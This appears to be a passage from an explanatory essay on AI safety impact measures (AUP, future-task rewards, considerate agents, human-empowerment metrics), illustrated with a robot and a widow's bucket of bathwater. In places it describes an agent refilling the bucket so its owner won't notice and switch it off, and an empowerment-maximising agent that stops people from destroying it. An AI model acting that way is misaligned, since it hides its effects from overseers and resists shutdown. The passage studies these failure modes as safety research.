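Turner replied that AUP is only meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to work out how much an event affects them. He said a reasonably far-sighted agent would walk around the bucket anyway, because kicking it disturbs most attainable utilities and there is no real risk in leaving it alone.

Armstrong answered that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket. Nearly every action closes off some possibilities forever, so an agent that avoided all large, irreversible effects on any utility function would do nothing. A useful robot kicks the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and there is something to gain, and whether each condition holds is a human value judgement.

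Another commenter summarized the disagreement as a dilemma. If the auxiliary set contains information about what people want from the water, AUP isn't value-agnostic, and Turner and Armstrong have nothing to argue about. If it doesn't, the robot may get the same penalty for kicking over precious water as for worthless water. Turner thought this summary was cogent, but said there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needs to do.

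The dilemma is hard to escape because the penalty depends only on the auxiliary rewards and on what the agent could do after acting or waiting. If two households differ only in how somebody feels about the water, the penalty is the same in both. A value-free penalty could still reflect the widow's reaction if she would switch the robot off on finding the bucket empty, since that would lower most of the robot's attainable utilities and a long enough rollout would include it. But the robot could avoid this part of the penalty by refilling the bucket from the tap before she noticed.

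Other commenters looked for ways to separate the cases without using human values. One expected the penalty to depend on the resources needed to recreate the contents, since any goal that needs the salt mixture loses roughly that amount. Another considered a bucket whose contents will later go into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salt is wrong. A rule against predictably affecting large amounts of energy would protect that bucket without referring to human judgement. Both suggestions work fairly well for industrial water, but they don't help the widow, whose water is easy to imitate and has no further use.

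A third commenter thought that designers settle such questions when they decide what the system tracks. If its model doesn't include salt levels, nobody can tell it to care about them. Armstrong agreed, because making some preferences impossible to express is already a partial choice between preferences.

### Using some human values but not all of them

Krakovna took a middle position and thought an impact measure could use information about human values as long as it needed less than full value learning, in which an AI tries to learn what people want in general. She suggested that the designer could use this information to lower the weight on the whole penalty when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire on the far side of the pool. The designer could also use it to give more weight to particular states or auxiliary goals, such as those that need the water in the bucket.

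The second option is more precise. A lower overall weight lets the robot kick over the bucket, but it also reduces the penalty for every other side effect on the way to the fire. Weighting the water separately avoids this, but someone has to know that the water matters.

Armstrong said he fully agreed with Krakovna. Low impact requires some human preferences because of cases like the bucket. It doesn't require all human preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect. For example, two neighbours who disagree about politics and religion may both expect a cleaner to leave the bathwater alone.

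### Why a mistake may do less harm in an auxiliary goal

Partial information is more useful if the method tolerates errors, and Matthew Barnett expected AUP to do so when he commented on TurnTrout's essay. A maximiser looks for the situation that scores highest on its goal, which is often one the designers didn't think of. An AUP agent never pursues its auxiliary goals, so it has no reason to look for such situations.

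Suppose a designer wants to protect a vase and writes a reward of 1 for every vase the robot's camera can see. The robot has a printer with enough paper for 99 pictures of vases. It would cover the walls with pictures if this reward were its primary goal, but it has no reason to print any if the reward is only an auxiliary goal.

However, attainable utility is a maximum, so it includes the pictures the robot could print. If we ignore printing time, the robot could get 100 per step with the vase intact and 99 with it broken. Breaking the vase therefore lowers this attainable utility by 1 percent, whereas it would lower the attainable utility of a correct goal by 100 percent. Breaking the printer lowers it by 99 percent, so the robot takes great care of the printer and very little of the vase.

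Barnett's argument still seems right about the worst outcomes, because the mistake doesn't make the robot do something bizarre. But the mistake does leave the robot free to do whatever its primary reward favours. If that reward is badly misspecified, the designer has lost the protection just when it is needed.

### One goal among thirty

A correct auxiliary goal can also fail to protect anything if it has too much company. By default, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards and a $\lambda$ of 0.67. Suppose that one of the 30 concerns the widow's bathwater, that all 30 have the same attainable utility if the robot waits, and that kicking the bucket reduces the bathwater goal to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The scaled penalty is

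$$0.67\times\frac{1}{30}\approx 0.022$$

and the reward for completing the task is 1. If kicking the bucket is the only way to complete the task, the robot kicks it.

If there is a way around the bucket, whether the robot spares it depends on the length of the detour. If we ignore the small penalties for ordinary moves, a five-move detour at the default discount factor of 0.996 lowers the robot's discounted reward by about 0.020, so the robot spares the bucket. A six-move detour lowers the reward by 0.024, so the robot doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, even one extra move can lower the reward by more than 0.022.

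Random goals in the gridworlds mostly avoided this problem because wedging a crate in a corner affected many of them. A goal added to protect one precious object may be the only one affected by what happens to that object. Adding more well-chosen goals makes this worse if they concern other things, because each new goal reduces the weight of the others.

The same arithmetic limits the damage from a mistaken goal. If a harmless action destroys the robot's ability to pursue one pointless goal in thirty, the penalty is again only 0.022. Barnett's tolerance for error therefore comes partly from how little any single goal counts, whether it is right or wrong. Gains are an exception because they have no upper limit. An action that makes one mistaken goal a hundred times easier to satisfy adds $0.67\times 99/30\approx 2.2$ to the penalty, enough to stop the robot from taking it.

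The designer could multiply the bathwater reward by 29, so that it makes up half of the scale. The penalty for kicking the bucket is then 0.335, but the penalty for destroying any one of the other goals drops to about 0.012. Choosing 29 over 5 or 500 is a judgment about how much the water matters compared with everything else in the house.

Nayebi's framework for agents that accept correction instead ranks the AUP-style penalty above the task, giving it enough extra weight to outweigh any gain in task utility. If task utility lies between $-B$ and $B$, and $c$ is the size of the penalty that must outweigh it, the penalty's weight must be more than $2B/c$ times the task's. When one of thirty auxiliary scores falls from 1 to 0, $c$ is 1/30, so the ratio must exceed $60B$. The task can then no longer outweigh the diluted penalty, but an auxiliary goal that responds to harmless changes can block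 useful work.

Nayebi's proofs don't depend on a particular auxiliary set. His example goals are keeping the off-switch usable and preserving the power supply, and he says that sufficiently diverse auxiliary goals are enough for reversibility. But under his theorem, an action is a failure of caution only if it changes one of the auxiliary scores. If no score depends on the bathwater, the robot can pour it away and still satisfy the theorem.

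For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring the penalty as a distance between the model's internal representations, which takes a single pass through the network. He reports that this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and expects agents that use tools for hours to need richer data. As with the SafeLife encoder, the description of the world depends on whatever the network learned.

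### Where the goals could come from

Turner and colleagues proposed taking auxiliary goals from a robot's earlier jobs. Designers might train it to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. When they gave it a more ambitious task, they would keep the three learned Q-functions as its auxiliary set. The robot would get a penalty for damaging vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment, and designers wouldn't have to list the ways it could do these things. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few such goals would be enough in environments the agent can only partly observe, but they didn't test this.

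With only three goals of equal size, losing one adds a penalty of 0.22 at the default weight, ten times the penalty for losing one of thirty. The description comes from the training tasks, which helps if those tasks cover what people care about. None of the three goals covers the widow's water, and a robot that has learned to clean might count a bucket of old bathwater as dirt. It also isn't enough for an auxiliary goal to be related to the robot's work. In SafeLife, using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal didn't help protect the green cells.

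Another source of information about human values is how people have left their surroundings. If a family has lived in a house for years and a vase in the hallway is still whole, they have probably been walking around it. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues developed a method that infers preferences from such evidence. The method might help with the bucket, since a widow is more likely to keep her husband's bathwater on a shelf than in the middle of a path. A commenter on Armstrong's example noted that people already reason this way when they assume that nobody leaves something precious in a cheap container where others will trip over it.

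The evidence is weakest for anything that has only just arrived. It also has to refer to features of the state, which somebody has to choose. Turner and colleagues point out that Shah's method assumes a correct reward function that is linear in those features, so each feature adds a fixed amount. Such a reward can't make the salt balance matter only when the bucket belongs to the factory, unless the designer has included that combination as a feature. If the features leave out salt, the robot can't learn anything about it from years of careful storage.

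Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, look ahead instead. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later. Their agent gets an additional reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

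$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i^*(s)$ is how well the agent could do that task starting from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. To keep the agent from interfering, as it does in the sushi example, a second version gives full credit if the agent can do each task at least as well as it could have by following a default course of action.

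They tested this in gridworlds and measured the average number of side effects per episode. In the last two levels, the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against walls on the way.

| Additional reward | Vase | Crate | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
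| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

On the last three levels, the task itself requires something irreversible, so rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails. Future tasks still give the agent a reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues also chose $\beta$ without looking at the side effects. They used the highest value that still let the agent earn full reward on its task, or at least 90 percent of that reward for the neural network. A designer could follow this rule in practice.

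The experiments don't show what human information would add, because $F$ gave every state of the gridworld the same probability of being the next goal. With that choice of $F$ and an environment without chance, the version with a default course of action creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it depends just as much on how the designer divides up the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning $F$ from human feedback. That could give more weight to vases than to air molecules, but it would work best for things that people ask robots to do, and the widow may never ask the robot to do anything with the water except leave it where it is.

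A designer can also skip reward functions altogether and use scores from chosen evaluators, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

### Other people's goals and abilities

All the Q-functions so far measure what the robot itself could achieve. In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the auxiliary goals belong to others in the environment. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an additional reward equal to the expected value of the final state for whoever acts next, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". This addresses the case of the robot that drops its owner's key down a drain, because the robot's reward now depends on what the owner can still achieve.

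One of their experiments also involves a key. Two agents in a gridworld each have to make a box, and both need the only key to the factory. With a coefficient of 0, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1, to −25, and raises the second's by 90, to −33, so the first agent returns it whenever the coefficient is above 1/90. Above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first.

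This goes further than AUP, because the agent has a reason to help as well as to avoid harm. In another example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through the garden. The agent takes a longer path when the gardener's coefficient is 1, but when it is 10, the agent gives up 50 points for a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define a version that gives no credit for improvements over the starting state, which is closer to the purpose of an impact measure. They note that the agent might still do some harm and offset it with just enough good.

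If the robot considers the widow's goals, and those goals depend on the water in the bucket, this approach would make it leave the water alone even though it has no use for it. But the goals are functions of the state, so the state has to record which water is in the bucket. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't try to work out how to obtain a realistic set of other people's goals. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and acknowledge that a wrong set could lead designers to believe that a harmful policy was protecting people.

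Basing auxiliary goals on several people's wishes also requires a way to compare those people. If the robot's model scores one resident's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the second resident counts a hundred times as much. AUP's auxiliary rewards have the same scaling problem, but here the arbitrary choice of units determines how much each person's wishes count.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid having to find out what anybody wants. They propose an AI that increases people's power, with particular concern for those who have little. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, treats a goal as a set of states. A person's capability $C_g$ for a goal $g$ is the discounted probability of reaching it, given how the person, other people and the AI are likely to behave.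 This combines ideas from relative reachability and attainable utility. The person's power is then

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

with 2 as the suggested exponent. Somebody who can reliably reach any one of four goals has $\log_2 4=2$ bits of power. The square favours reliable options. A person who can certainly bring about either of two outcomes has 1 bit, but if a coin toss decides between them whatever the person does, the sum is $2\times(1/2)^2=1/2$ and the power is −1 bit.

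The measure gives every possible goal equal weight, so the result depends on how the designer separates one goal from another. In the earlier example, a vase can break into eight arrangements of shards. Suppose this time that a person can rearrange the shards. If there is one goal for "intact" and one for "broken", the person has 1 bit of power before the vase breaks and 0 bits afterwards. If each arrangement is a separate goal, the person has $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits before and $\log_2 8=3$ bits afterwards. The measured loss from breaking the same vase therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.17 bits.

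Heitzig and Potham recognise this distortion in an appendix, where they note that some goals may come in many more variations than others and that some may be much broader. They propose deriving the goals from the AI's world model instead, for instance by making every state a goal. This removes one list that a designer could get wrong or manipulate, but the world model's level of detail then determines how much each loss of power counts. They say independent testers should examine that level of detail and the choice of goals, among other things, since errors in either could lead to wishful thinking.

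Errors matter more here than in an AUP penalty, because the agent tries to increase the measure. To limit the damage, Heitzig and Potham have the agent maximise "softly", choosing better-scoring actions more often without always taking the best one. They also describe using the measure as a constraint on an AI that pursues another task, which would be closer to AUP. In their analysis, the maximising agent usually lets people pause it, but for most settings stops them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently.

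They suggest that the AI could also start out ignorant of people's goals and gradually give more weight to the ones people seem to have. With enough evidence, it could learn that the widow wants to keep the water. It would then be learning individual people's goals, which the original proposal tried to avoid.
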